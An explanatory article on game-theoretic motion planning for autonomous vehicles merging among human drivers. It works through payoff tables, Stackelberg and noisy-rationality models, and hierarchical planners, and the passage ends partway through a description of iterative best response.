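# Game-theoretic planning for autonomous vehicles among human drivers, and the evidence for its safety

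## Planning a drive when other drivers respond

Game-theoretic planning computes what an autonomous vehicle should do in traffic when its movements change what the people around it do. It draws on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what several parties choose. Engineers have applied it to lane changes, roundabouts, junctions without signals and, very often, highway merges.

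A car merging from an entry ramp has a short stretch of lane in which to join faster traffic. Another car is slightly behind it in the main lane. The driver behind may ease off if the ramp car starts to move over, or close the gap if it hesitates. The two cannot talk, so each has to guess what the other will do. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, call merging a classic setting for a two-player game because space and time are short and the merging vehicle often has just one nearby driver to deal with. Here the car on the ramp is the *ego vehicle*, the automated vehicle whose decisions the planner computes, and a human drives the other car.

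### Predict first, then plan

Most planning software works in sequence. A prediction module uses the recent motion of surrounding vehicles to forecast their paths over the next few seconds, and a planning module then searches for a path that avoids them. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) describes this as treating the forecasts as "unalterable moving obstacles". This causes few problems in light traffic. In dense traffic, the forecast may show every car in the main lane holding its speed, with no gap long enough to enter. The autonomous vehicle then brakes and waits at the end of the ramp, where a human driver would have edged over to open a gap. The forecast doesn't include other drivers making room, because the prediction module produced it before there was a plan for them to react to.

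Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this failure in 2010 as the "freezing robot problem", in work on robots that move through crowds of pedestrians. Past a certain crowd density, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves. Trautman's 2013 thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that this happens mainly because the planner doesn't model people making room, not because its forecasts spread out with time until they cover the whole floor. Even with each person's exact trajectory, such a planner will freeze or swerve if the crowd takes certain shapes. For example, it treats a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder as impassable, although they would part for anyone who approached.

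Trautman tested the idea over 488 runs in a university dining hall at lunchtime. At densities near one person per square metre, a planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that had one. In one run the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way, so freezing and related failures are a safety problem as well as a nuisance. However, pedestrians can stop within a step, and the dining hall runs don't measure how readily drivers make room at highway speed. For cars, Fisac and colleagues also say that the predict-then-plan pipeline can be excessively cautious and in some cases unsafe. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) still describes this pipeline as the traditional approach and identifies it as a cause of frozen robots.

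The alternative is an *interaction-aware planner*, which predicts how other road users will respond to the ego vehicle's own actions. Its *driver model* predicts what a human driver will do. The planner needs this prediction to choose a plan, but the prediction depends on the plan. Game theory offers several ways to resolve this circularity, and they differ mainly in what they assume about who reacts to whom.

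### The merge as a game

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a *payoff* for each player in every outcome. Papers also use the terms "reward" or "utility", and some use costs, where lower is better. In the merge game below, which uses invented payoffs, the ego vehicle merges or waits, and the human yields or keeps speed. The first number in each cell is the ego vehicle's payoff, and the second is the human's.

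| | Human yields | Human keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego vehicle merges** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **Ego vehicle waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Each player prefers to go first but can tolerate going second. If both hold back, everyone loses time, and if both go, they crash. A working planner or simulator calculates the payoffs with a formula. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016) define the payoff for simulated highway drivers as a weighted sum of four terms: breaches of a safety zone around the car, speed, distance to the car ahead, and effort. Ordinary braking counts as one unit of effort and hard braking as five. The safety zone has a far larger weight than the other three terms.

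A *best response* is the action with the highest payoff given what the others do. If the human yields, the ego vehicle gets 3 from merging and 0 from waiting, so its best response is to merge. If the human keeps speed, the ego vehicle gets −10 from merging and 1 from waiting, so its best response is to wait. Likewise, the human's best response is to yield if the ego vehicle merges (1 against −10) and to keep speed if it waits (3 against 0).

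A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. In symbols, the choices (s₁\*, …, s_N\*) are an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative action s_i,

u_i(s_i\*, s₋ᵢ\*) ≥ u_i(s_i, s₋ᵢ\*),

where u_i is player i's payoff and s₋ᵢ\* stands for what everyone else does. The merge game has two such outcomes in which both players act definitely: merge/yield and wait/keep. (There is a third in which both randomise. The ego vehicle merges with probability 3/14, the human keeps speed with probability 3/14, and they crash about one time in twenty-two.) The definition gives no reason to prefer merge/yield to wait/keep. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, list this choice among the open difficulties of game-theoretic driving models, since settling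 it takes some further assumption about convention or right of way.

One such assumption is an order of play. In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader acts first and a follower responds to the leader's action. Suppose the ego vehicle leads. If it merges, the human's best response is to yield, and the ego vehicle gets 3. If it waits, the human keeps speed, and the ego vehicle gets 1. It therefore merges, and wait/keep is no longer a solution. If the human leads, the same reasoning gives wait/keep. Either driver gets two points more by leading than by following, which *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) calls the "first mover advantage". But the advantage exists only if the follower can see the leader's action before choosing and both agree on who leads.

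The predict-then-plan pipeline makes the human a permanent leader, because it treats the other car's path as fixed and plans the ego vehicle's path around it. Fisac and colleagues point out that some early interaction-aware planners did the reverse, treating the human as a pure follower who takes the ego vehicle's future path as settled and accommodates it completely.

The table allows each player one move, but a real merge takes several seconds and many small adjustments. How much the follower has to know during the merge depends on the information structure. With *open-loop* information, the players fix whole plans in advance. With *feedback* information, they choose again from the current state at every step. An open-loop leader therefore assumes that the human knows where the ego vehicle will be seconds from now and has already adapted to it. A feedback leader assumes only that the human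 sees what the ego vehicle is doing at the moment. In a simulation by Fisac and colleagues, a trajectory optimiser assumed that the human would respond to the car's planned path. The car moved over before it had passed the human's car, and the two collided. Frequent replanning reduces the problem because the ego vehicle can drop a plan that is going badly, but each new plan makes the same assumption.

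### Drivers who reason a little, or unreliably

Nash and Stackelberg solutions both assume that people always choose their best response and reason about one another without limit. Two common driver models relax these assumptions.

*Level-k reasoning* limits how deeply drivers reason about one another. A level-0 driver acts by reflex and ignores how others might react, a level-1 driver best responds to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver to level-1 drivers, and so on. In an example from Li and colleagues, a level-0 driver who sees an obstacle brakes hard without considering the car behind. A level-1 driver assumes that whoever is behind will also just brake, perhaps too late, and changes lane instead. *CHARMS* (2025), a driving model that uses the same scheme, justifies the one-level gap by citing findings on overconfidence, which show that people tend to think others reason less deeply than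 they do.

In the merge game, the outcome depends on both drivers' levels. Suppose level-0 drivers act as though the road were empty, so the ego vehicle merges and the human keeps speed. At level 1, the ego vehicle waits and the human yields. At level 2, the ego vehicle merges and the human keeps speed again. Two level-1 players therefore both hold back, and two level-2 players crash. One goes and the other gives way only when one level is odd and the other even. A planner that uses this model requires the other driver's level and a sensible level-0 rule, because all the higher levels are computed from that rule.

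*Noisy rationality* leaves the depth alone and makes the choice unreliable. A person usually, but not always, picks the higher-payoff action:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × payoff of that action).

The probability of each action is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions. The *rationality parameter* β, also known as inverse temperature or precision, sets how reliably the person picks the better action. With two actions whose payoffs differ by one point, the better one has a probability of 50% at β = 0, about 73% at β = 1 and about 95% at β = 3. Fisac and colleagues use this rule for the human driver, counting the payoff over the rest of the encounter instead of a single move. If all the players are noisy and each takes the others' noise into account, the result is a quantal response equilibrium. *EvoQRE* (2026) uses this equilibrium to simulate traffic, and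 describes it as approaching uniformly random choice as the parameter goes to zero and Nash equilibrium as it goes to infinity.

Under this formula, errors become rarer the worse their consequences, so fatal mistakes are the rarest of all. That seems reasonable for a driver who has seen the situation and misjudges it slightly. It is a poor description of a driver who is looking at a phone and has not noticed the ego vehicle, because that driver's chance of keeping speed does not depend on how bad a crash would be.

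### When the two drivers play different equilibria

Suppose the planner selects the merge/yield equilibrium and merges, while the human selects wait/keep and keeps speed. Each action is part of an equilibrium, but together they give both drivers a payoff of −10. In the opposite mismatch, the planner waits, the human yields, and both get 0.

Geary and Gouk (2020), in *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards*, analyze a lane change with nearly the same table and find the same crash when both cars assume that they lead. One remedy they study is for each driver to mix some of the other's payoff into their own. This helps, but too much altruism also causes conflict, because two fully altruistic drivers each yield to the other. For their table, with degrees of altruism drawn uniformly at random, simple mixing leaves half of all pairings in conflict, and their improved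 formula leaves about 39%. Even the improved result assumes that each car knows the other's payoffs and degree of altruism, which no car on a real road does.

*Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Kataria, Yan and Liu, 2026) tested such mismatches on one-tenth-scale cars at a crossing. A leader and a follower passed in order, but two leaders collided. Two followers both stopped, as did two cars that ran a symmetric Nash planner from equal positions, and the Nash pair stayed stopped. In simulation, the two-leader case had been rated safe, with one car giving way, and the authors attributed the difference to noisy estimates of position and speed. But the simulated cars may have collided too, because their centres came within 2.3 centimetres of each other, close enough for bodies of any realistic size at that scale to overlap. A car with the leader's role did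 yield to one that held its speed, because the predicted penalty for a collision outweighed the benefit of going first. A wrong assumption about roles therefore need not end in a crash if the planner detects the conflict and reacts in time.

Some planners pick an equilibrium by rule. *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023) picks the one with the lowest total cost to both sides. This rule can't decide the merge game, where both equilibria have the same total, 4, and in any game the human may not follow the same rule. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) have the robot infer from people's movements which equilibrium they are heading for, then plan for the same one. In their simulations, this improved the robot's predictions and lowered the cost for everyone. However,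 the robot needs time to observe people's movements, and a car on a short ramp has little time before it must merge.

The other option is to choose the action with the least bad worst case. In the merge game, the ego vehicle then waits and the human yields, which leads to the standstill again. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) find the same dilemma between a vehicle and a family about to cross the road in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*. The vehicle prefers the equilibrium in which it keeps its speed and the family waits, but even a small chance that the family steps out quickly makes this less attractive. Full caution on both sides gives gridlock. They propose a middle course in which each player prepares for limited departures from the expected behaviour. In their example, the vehicle slows down and the family waits, an outcome that neither Nash equilibrium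 nor full caution would produce.

How much risk a planner accepts also depends on the payoffs. If the human keeps speed with probability p, merging has an expected payoff of 3 − 13p and waiting has p, so the ego vehicle does better by merging whenever p is below 3/14, or about 21%. A planner that solved this game perfectly would accept a one-in-five chance of a crash. If the ego vehicle's crash payoff were −10,000, the threshold would fall to about 0.03%. The human's payoffs matter just as much. A driver who is confident that an automated car will always brake at the last moment might value merge/keep at 2 instead of −10. Keeping speed is then that driver's best response whatever the ego vehicle does, and wait/keep is the only equilibrium left, but a planner still using the original table will predict that the driver yields.

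Evidence about a game-theoretic planner therefore has to show whether the planner solves its game in the time available on the road, whether the game describes real drivers' payoffs, reasoning and mistakes, and whether the resulting driving is safe.

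## Hierarchical game planners, step by step

Hierarchical game planners use a coarse game to plan the next few seconds and a detailed optimisation to plan the next fraction of a second. They divide the work because computing in full detail every adjustment two drivers make to each other during a merge would take until long after the gap had closed. Fisac and colleagues introduced this division to fix an earlier planner that had only the detailed part.

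### The human as a pure follower

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that chooses the ego vehicle's path by working out how the human would best respond to it. The planner assumes that the human forecasts the ego vehicle's path over a short horizon, gets it exactly right, and picks the best path in reply. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, explains that this replaces the more obvious model, a game in which neither driver knows the other's payoffs, because no known method solves such a game over continuous positions and speeds, and people don't seem to compute equilibria in everyday traffic.

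Write u_A for the ego vehicle's planned steering and acceleration, u_H for the human's, x for the starting state, and R_A and R_H for the two total payoffs. The human's reply is

u_H\*(x, u_A) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_A, u_H),

and the ego vehicle's plan is

u_A\* = the u_A that maximises R_A(x, u_A, u_H\*(x, u_A)).

One optimisation is nested inside the other. The ego vehicle carries out the first step of its plan and then solves the whole problem again, a routine called *model predictive control* (MPC). Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the human's payoffs from demonstrations in a driving simulator by searching for a payoff function that would make the demonstrated driving close to optimal.

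The planner improves a candidate plan by following the gradient of the ego vehicle's payoff:

dR_A/du_A = ∂R_A/∂u_A + (∂R_A/∂u_H)(∂u_H\*/∂u_A).

The term before the plus sign is the gain from changing the ego plan if the human's path stays fixed. The product after it is the *influence term*. Its two factors are the shift in the human's best plan when the ego plan changes and the value of that shift to the ego vehicle.

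No formula exists for u_H\*, because it is the output of an optimisation, but its slope can still be found. At the human's best plan, no small change improves the human's payoff, so ∂R_H/∂u_H = 0. This has to remain true when the ego plan moves. Differentiating it with respect to u_A and rearranging gives

∂u_H\*/∂u_A = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ (∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_A).

In an invented example, each driver's action is one number. The ego vehicle moves a fraction e of the way into the human's lane, and the human brakes at h metres per second squared. The human dislikes both braking and falling short of the braking needed for a comfortable gap, 4e, so R_H = −h² − (h − 4e)². The second derivative in h is −4 and the mixed derivative is 8, so the slope of the human's best response is 2. For each tenth of the lane that the ego vehicle moves into, the planner predicts an extra 0.2 m/s² of braking by the human,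 which it can use to make room for itself. A human who hasn't noticed the ego vehicle won't brake in response, so the true slope in that case is zero.

With this planner, the simulated car merged in front of a human driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to push them into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that the human would go first. Sadigh and colleagues found that the car merged behind the human when the planner treated them as a moving obstacle instead. Nobody programmed these manoeuvres by hand, although in several demonstrations the car's payoff rewarded the desired effect, for example by penalising the square of the human's speed. Sadigh also tried the controller on people in a driving simulator, and warns that the driver model wouldn't work in adversarial encounters and that some aggressive drivers would not brake for a merging car.

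The slope formula also assumes that nothing constrains the human's best plan, but a real driver is limited by the car's brakes and the edge of the road. Burger, Fischer and colleagues add such limits in *Interaction-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles using Bi-level Optimization*. They replace the human's optimisation with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that hold at a constrained optimum, and solve for both cars at once. To make the replacement valid, they first approximate the human's problem with a simpler one that has linear constraints and quadratic costs.

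In one simulation by Burger and colleagues, the ego vehicle started ten metres ahead of a human who wanted to drive at 15 m/s. It changed lanes immediately at about 10 m/s, so the human had to brake. They tried two remedies. The first was to give the human's objective some weight in the planner. This made the ego vehicle speed up as it changed lanes, but with nearly all the weight on the human it became as cautious as a predict-then-plan system. The second was a rule that the ego vehicle may not make the human brake harder than 2 m/s². The rule limits only the braking the model predicts, so a driver who reacts late may have to brake much harder. The planner also assumes that the human knows the ego vehicle's path. Burger and colleagues justify this on the grounds that people can predict other cars over short periods, but their planner looks six seconds ahead.

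### Why the full game is too large

Fisac and colleagues instead modelled the encounter as a game with feedback information, so the human doesn't need to know the ego vehicle's plan. Dynamic programming can solve such a game. It computes the value of every possible situation at the last time step, then uses those values to compute the values one step earlier, and so on back to the present.

The number of possible situations makes this difficult. A detailed model of two cars has a joint state with eight dimensions. Even with just 20 values per dimension, there are 25.6 billion states, and the computer has to evaluate every pair of actions in each state at every time step.

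Fisac and colleagues get around this by arguing that an interaction over several seconds depends on roughly where the cars are and how fast they are going, and that the fine detail of vehicle motion matters little. They also think it reasonable to model human drivers as reasoning in similarly rough terms. Their planner therefore has two layers:

| | Strategic layer | Tactical layer |
|---|---|---|
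| **Time step** | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| **Horizon** | 5 s | 0.5 s |
| **Vehicle model** | Relative position, relative speed, position across the road | Bicycle model (one front and one rear wheel per car) |
| **Interaction** | Feedback Stackelberg game | Repeated best responses between short plans |
| **Output** | A value for every state | Steering and acceleration |

### The strategic layer

The strategic layer covers a straight highway on which the human drives at close to 30 m/s (108 km/h). Only the distance between the cars matters, not their positions along the road. Each car can reach any sideways speed up to 2.5 m/s within one time step, fast enough to change lanes in about 1.5 seconds.

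Fisac and colleagues built this layer in two versions. The first keeps the human in the left lane, so a state consists of the relative position, the ego vehicle's position across the road and the relative speed. Its grid has 101 × 17 × 43 = 73,831 states. The second also lets the human change lanes, which adds a dimension, and its grid has 75 × 12 × 12 × 21 = 226,800 states. The second grid uses fewer points in every dimension the two share. With as many points per dimension as the first, it would have had about 1.26 million states.

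In each half-second step, the ego vehicle acts as leader and the human sees its current action before responding. Let r_A and r_H be the payoffs from a single step, a_A and a_H the actions, and s′ the state they lead to. V_A(s, k) and V_H(s, k) are what state s is worth to each driver from step k onwards, and both are zero after the last step. For every state, working backwards in time, the computer does the following:

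1. It calculates the human's payoff for every pair of actions: Q_H(s, a_A, a_H) = r_H(s, a_A, a_H) + V_H(s′, k+1).
2. It turns these payoffs into probabilities with the noisy-rationality rule: P(a_H | s, a_A) ∝ exp(β × Q_H(s, a_A, a_H)).
3. It averages the ego vehicle's payoff over the human's possible responses: Q_A(s, a_A) = Σ P(a_H | s, a_A) × [r_A(s, a_A, a_H) + V_A(s′, k+1)], where the sum runs over the human's actions.
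4. It selects the ego action with the highest Q_A and stores that number as V_A(s, k). It stores the human's average payoff under the same ego action as V_H(s, k).

The planner has to store the human's values because the human also plans ahead. A driver may brake now to avoid being boxed in two seconds later, and the ego vehicle can predict this only if the table records how bad being boxed in would be for the human.

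The amount of computation is proportional to the number of states times the ego vehicle's actions, the human's actions and the number of steps. On the larger grid, a third car would add its own relative position, relative speed and position across the road, multiplying the states by 75 × 21 × 12 = 18,900, to about 4.3 billion. The third driver's actions would increase the computation further. Fisac and colleagues therefore limit the game to two cars.

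They computed their tables before the simulated drives. They expect later hardware to compute them while the vehicle is driving, since all the states in one time step can be updated in parallel. Until then, a vehicle would need tables prepared in advance for each kind of scenario it might meet. A table for a straight two-lane highway can't be used at a roundabout, and changing the payoffs or β also requires a new table.

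### One backward step on the merge table

The merge game from the previous section can serve as the last step of such a calculation, so nothing comes after it. Take β = 0.3. If the ego vehicle merges, the human gets 1 from yielding and −10 from keeping speed. The difference is 11 points, so the human yields with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.3 × 11)), about 96.4%. Merging is then worth 0.964 × 3 − 0.036 × 10, or about 2.5, to the ego vehicle. If it waits, the human keeps speed with a probability of 71%, and waiting is worth about 0.7. With β = 0.05, the human's choices are close to random:

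| β | Human yields if ego merges | Human keeps speed if ego waits | Value of merging | Value of waiting | Ego's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 96% | 71% | 2.5 | 0.7 | Merge |
| **0.05** | 63% | 54% | −1.8 | 0.5 | Wait |

At β = 0.3, the table stores 2.5 for the ego vehicle and about 0.6 for the human. For the ego vehicle, any action half a second earlier that leads to this state is therefore worth its immediate payoff plus 2.5. Suppose that speeding up to get there has an immediate payoff of −0.5, and that holding back has a payoff of 0 but leads to a state worth 0.7. Speeding up is then worth 2.0 and holding back 0.7, so the ego vehicle starts to accelerate before there is a gap to enter.

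The planner switches from waiting to merging at a β of about 0.135. The predicted chance of a crash at that point is still 18%, so noise in the driver model doesn't make up for the small crash penalty in this table.

The rationality parameter β can also only be interpreted relative to the scale of the payoffs. If every payoff were ten times larger, β = 0.03 would produce the same behaviour as 0.3 does here, so values of β from different planners can't be compared directly.

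A lower β does not always make a planner more cautious, either. The driver from the previous section who is confident that the ego vehicle will brake values keeping speed against a merging car at 2 instead of −10. A planner that knows these payoffs rates merging at −6.5 when β is 1 and at −3.5 when β is 0. Merging rates higher at the lower β because the planner assumes the driver acts more randomly, which makes a stubborn driver more likely to yield. Waiting still rates higher than merging in this table, but it might not with a smaller crash penalty.

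### The tactical layer

The vehicle never carries out the strategic layer's actions. It uses only the stored values. Every tenth of a second is one step in the tactical layer, which looks for the five steps of steering and acceleration that maximise

the sum of r_A over the short plan + V_A(g(x_end)),

where x_end is the detailed state at the end of the plan and g converts it to a state on the strategic grid. The added value is the *terminal term*. A planner that looks only half a second ahead has little reason to begin overtaking, since pulling out has an immediate cost and the benefit comes seconds later. The terminal term brings that later benefit into the short calculation.

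In principle, a good enough terminal term makes a long horizon unnecessary. In *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026) point out that even a one-step plan would be optimal if the term were the exact optimal value of everything after the horizon and no constraints applied beyond it. The values used by Fisac and colleagues are exact only for the simplified game, and only up to the grid spacing. If that game misrepresents how drivers respond, the error affects the steering through the terminal term.

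The strategic values also help keep trajectory optimisers, which improve a path through small changes, from getting stuck. An optimiser can stay behind a slow car because every slightly different path is worse, even though a very different path around the car is better. *Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes a related problem on the racetrack. Mixed-integer optimisation can choose the manoeuvre and the exact path together, but the computation grows rapidly with the horizon, so many racing planners choose the manoeuvre first and then refine the path. Fisac and colleagues don't fix the manoeuvre in advance. Their table gives higher values to states on the way to a successful pass, which guides the optimiser towards those states.

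The tactical layer still predicts the human over the next half second. It finds the human's best short path in response to a candidate ego plan, improves the ego plan with that path held fixed, and repeats. Fisac and colleagues left out the influence term by setting ∂u_H\*/∂u_A to zero, so the layer looks for a pair of short plans that are best responses to each other and does not exploit the human's reaction.

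### Three manoeuvres with a simulated human

Fisac and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated two-lane highway. A trajectory optimiser stood in for the human driver of the other car and accurately predicted the ego vehicle's motion over the next half second. Both cars received payoffs for safety, progress and being in the left lane. The ego vehicle also had a slightly higher target speed and was rewarded for being in front. A run counted as successful if the ego vehicle overtook the other car and merged ahead of it, so the success criterion measured progress, not safety.

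| | Tactical layer alone | Hierarchical, human assumed to stay in lane | Hierarchical, human may change lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy merge** (ego starts ahead, in the right lane) | Merges slowly | Merges quickly | Merges quickly |
| **Hard merge** (ego starts behind, in the right lane) | Overtakes but stays in the right lane | Overtakes and merges | Overtakes and merges |
| **Overtaking** (ego starts behind, in the same lane) | Speeds up, then brakes and stays behind | Passes on the right and returns to the left lane | Closes in from behind, then passes on whichever side is free |

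These are case studies, without rates of success or collision. They show that the strategic values change what the car does, sometimes in ways that would be unwelcome on a road. While overtaking, the car whose model kept the human in the left lane reached 39.94 m/s, or about 144 km/h, almost 18 km/h above its target speed. With the fuller model, the car drove up behind the human to pressure them into moving over, which Fisac and colleagues call "tailgating". They argue that solving the game doesn't in itself make a vehicle aggressive, because the designer chooses the payoffs and can include terms for courtesy and comfort. That is true of the method, but the payoffs in these runs rewarded being in front.

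The simulated human also knew the ego vehicle's path for the next half second, which is exactly how far ahead the tactical layer plans. This made the test easier than one with a driver who glances at the mirror once every few seconds.

Fisac and colleagues then tested whether the strategic layer helped only because it looked further ahead. They extended the tactical planner's horizon from 0.5 to 2 seconds and started its search from several different paths, including full left and full right steering. This version was too slow to run in real time, and they couldn't extend the horizon beyond 2 seconds. It still failed to overtake, even when the simulated human knew its plan. The ego vehicle sped up behind the human, who sped up to avoid a collision, and the ego vehicle stayed behind. When the human instead held a steady 24 m/s, the ego vehicle approached from behind and had to brake abruptly,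 because at every step it predicted that the human was about to accelerate as hard as possible.

They concluded that the information structure matters as well as the horizon. The abrupt braking supports this, since it follows from the assumption that the human will adapt to a plan they can't see. The failure to overtake is weaker evidence. Two lane changes of a second and a half each take three seconds, so a two-second horizon couldn't have covered the whole manoeuvre under any information structure. A five-second open-loop game would have been a better comparison, but it required too much computation.

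In another test, Fisac and colleagues restored the influence term to the tactical layer. This caused the collision described in the previous section, which occurred in the hard merge with both versions of the strategic layer. In the overtaking scenario, the version with the human fixed in the left lane became similarly aggressive. The term made no difference in other situations, and since it also takes a lot of computation, they recommend leaving it out for these scenarios. The collision also shows that the strategic layer can't be relied on to prevent crashes. Its value is counted only at the end of the half-second plan, and by then the tactical model has presumably already predicted that the human will make room.

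Finally, they varied the rationality parameter β in the strategic layer. The ego vehicle overtook the human at β = 1, the value they used in the main runs, but stayed behind at values below 0.3 because passing a human who might do anything is too risky. It waits in the merge table at β = 0.05 for the same reason.

### Games with several decision levels

The planner of Fisac and colleagues is one design among many. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, give a general definition that covers any number of drivers and levels. At level 1, a driver might choose a manoeuvre, such as turning or waiting, and at level 2 a trajectory that carries it out. A complete strategy for driver i contains one action per level:

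s_i = (a_i,1, a_i,2, …, a_i,K).

A function f_i,κ lists the actions still available to the driver at level κ after the choices at the levels above. For example, a driver who has decided to slow down can no longer choose a trajectory that speeds up. Payoffs depend on everyone's complete strategies.

The definition doesn't specify who moves first. In Sarkar and Czarnecki's lane-change example, the ego vehicle is the leader, so it moves first. Their other example is an automated car turning right at a red light, where this is legal, as a human driver approaches on the cross street. Neither knows what the other is about to do, so they choose simultaneously.

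The algorithm solves the game from the bottom level up. In the right-turn example, the automated car can turn or wait and the human can slow down or not, which gives four pairs of manoeuvres. For each pair, the algorithm lists the trajectories that fit, calculates their payoffs and solves a small game between them. The results fill the four cells of a table like the merge table, which the algorithm then solves to choose the manoeuvres. If a trajectory game has more than one equilibrium, the algorithm has to keep them all, so two equilibria in each of the four games would produce 16 different manoeuvre tables.

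Backward induction normally requires subgames, which are parts of a game that can be solved separately because every player knows that play has reached them. The trajectory games are not subgames, since neither driver knows which manoeuvre the other has chosen. Sarkar and Czarnecki argue that the method still works because each driver's trajectory must match their manoeuvre and everyone knows this. The algorithm solves each trajectory game as if both drivers already knew both manoeuvres. This assumption is plausible once the cars have begun their manoeuvres, but less so in the first moments, when a driver who is slowing down looks much like one who isn't.

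Sarkar and Czarnecki's algorithm passes values up from trajectories to manoeuvres within a single five-second plan, while the planner of Fisac and colleagues passes them down from the long-range game to the short-range optimiser. The general version of Sarkar and Czarnecki's algorithm leaves open how drivers reason at each level, so it can use Nash equilibrium, level-k reasoning or noisy choice. Sarkar and Czarnecki later compared such variants with recorded traffic.

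### More cars, and other ways to connect the layers

Researchers have recently tried to build planners that handle more than two cars. *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses "hierarchical" in a different sense, for a ranking of road users by how closely they affect the ego vehicle. At a junction, the road users whose paths cross the ego vehicle's path come first, followed by those whose paths cross theirs, and so on. The planner includes as many of these groups in the game as its computer can handle. It also merges road users on parallel paths into one player, so a crowd on a crossing counts once.

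In one of their examples, this reduces a game with 26 players to one with four. Each player can only go or yield, so the number of combinations falls from about 67 million to 16. In simulations with nine or ten vehicles, the planner reached decisions in under 10 milliseconds. It calculates payoffs from the players' current positions and speeds, and each player chooses only once per game, so it doesn't need a grid of possible future states like the one Fisac and colleagues use. It determines who goes first, but not how the players move.

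Liu and colleagues compare this with *pairwise games*, in which the ego vehicle plays a separate game against each road user and takes the most cautious result. Suppose another car has priority over the ego vehicle but is waiting for a pedestrian. A pairwise planner needlessly yields to that car, while Liu and colleagues' planner accounts for the wait and goes. The time saved depends on the other driver actually yielding to the pedestrian.

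They also offer a proof of safety, but it assumes that the payoffs are designed so that the Nash decision is safe for the players in the game. Under that assumption, the proof shows that leaving out more distant road users does no harm, because their paths don't cross the ego vehicle's. Safety therefore depends mostly on the design of the payoffs. In one of their simulations, the payoffs reflected only the rule that the first to arrive goes first, and the ego vehicle crashed into a car that broke the rule. It stopped in time once they added a payoff term for safety.

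*Beyond Self-Play* (2026) handles larger groups by putting the drivers in an order. Each driver's high-level command, a manoeuvre plus some waypoints, depends on the traffic and on the commands of drivers earlier in the order. A lower layer turns the commands into continuous motion. If six drivers have four manoeuvres each, deciding jointly means choosing among 4,096 combinations, while deciding in sequence means scoring only 24 options. The method is meant for traffic simulation, where one program controls every car and can impose the order, whereas drivers on a real road would have to settle the order among themselves.

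Fisac and colleagues' two-car planner always makes the ego vehicle the leader. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) lets the leader and follower roles adapt, but the ego vehicle still plans movements intended to influence the human driver.

Other designs differ in what the game passes to the layer below. In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the game layer plans five seconds ahead, with one decision for each second, and runs five times a second. It determines the order in which the cars merge. After the merge point, an MPC controller steers the ego vehicle and treats the cars in front and behind as moving obstacles. The planner therefore stops modeling the interaction at the handover. If the driver behind changes their mind during the lane change, the controller can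 avoid them but can't account for how they will respond.

*A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints* (2025) keeps the Stackelberg game inside the controller while the car overtakes, and uses data from real drivers to allow for differences between their predicted and actual responses. It criticises an earlier game-based planner for treating lane changes as instantaneous. The strategic layer of Fisac and colleagues makes a less drastic version of the same simplification.

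Some hierarchical planners don't use a game. *Hierarchical Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2026) assigns probabilities to changes of manoeuvre and adds random noise to the predicted motion. It also ties each manoeuvre to a model of how the ego vehicle moves, so the upper layer chooses only manoeuvres the lower layer can carry out.

The truck planner of Hamze and colleagues is closer to the original idea because it combines a short plan with a terminal term. Like Fisac and colleagues' planner, it works backwards over a grid, but its grid covers only the truck's own position, lane, speed and progress through a lane change. It represents other vehicles by their predicted positions, so adding vehicles doesn't multiply the states. The terminal term comes from a neural network trained beforehand by reinforcement learning, rather than from a precomputed game. In simulated traffic that reacted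 to the truck, a version with a three-step horizon had no collisions and the lowest cost of the methods compared.

Within those three steps, however, the planner assumes that every other vehicle holds its current acceleration whatever the truck does. Other drivers' reactions can affect the planner's decisions only through the neural network. Unlike a game-theoretic model, the network has no explicit payoffs or rationality parameter for those drivers that an engineer could check against recorded driving.

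## Equilibrium solvers and planners built on learned predictions

The grid in Fisac and colleagues' planner holds a value for every situation that two cars could get into. The number of situations grows rapidly as vehicles are added, so planners for more vehicles usually drop the grid. They start from where the cars are now and look for a set of plans, one per vehicle, in which each plan is a best response to the others. The solution covers only one course of events. If another driver does something else, the planner has to solve the game again, so it needs to solve it quickly.

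### Iterative best response

The most common way to find such plans is iterative best response:

1. Give every vehicle a starting plan, such as holding its lane and speed.
2. Pick one vehicle, keep the other plans fixed, and compute its best plan.
3. Do the same for each of the other vehicles in turn, always using the latest plans.
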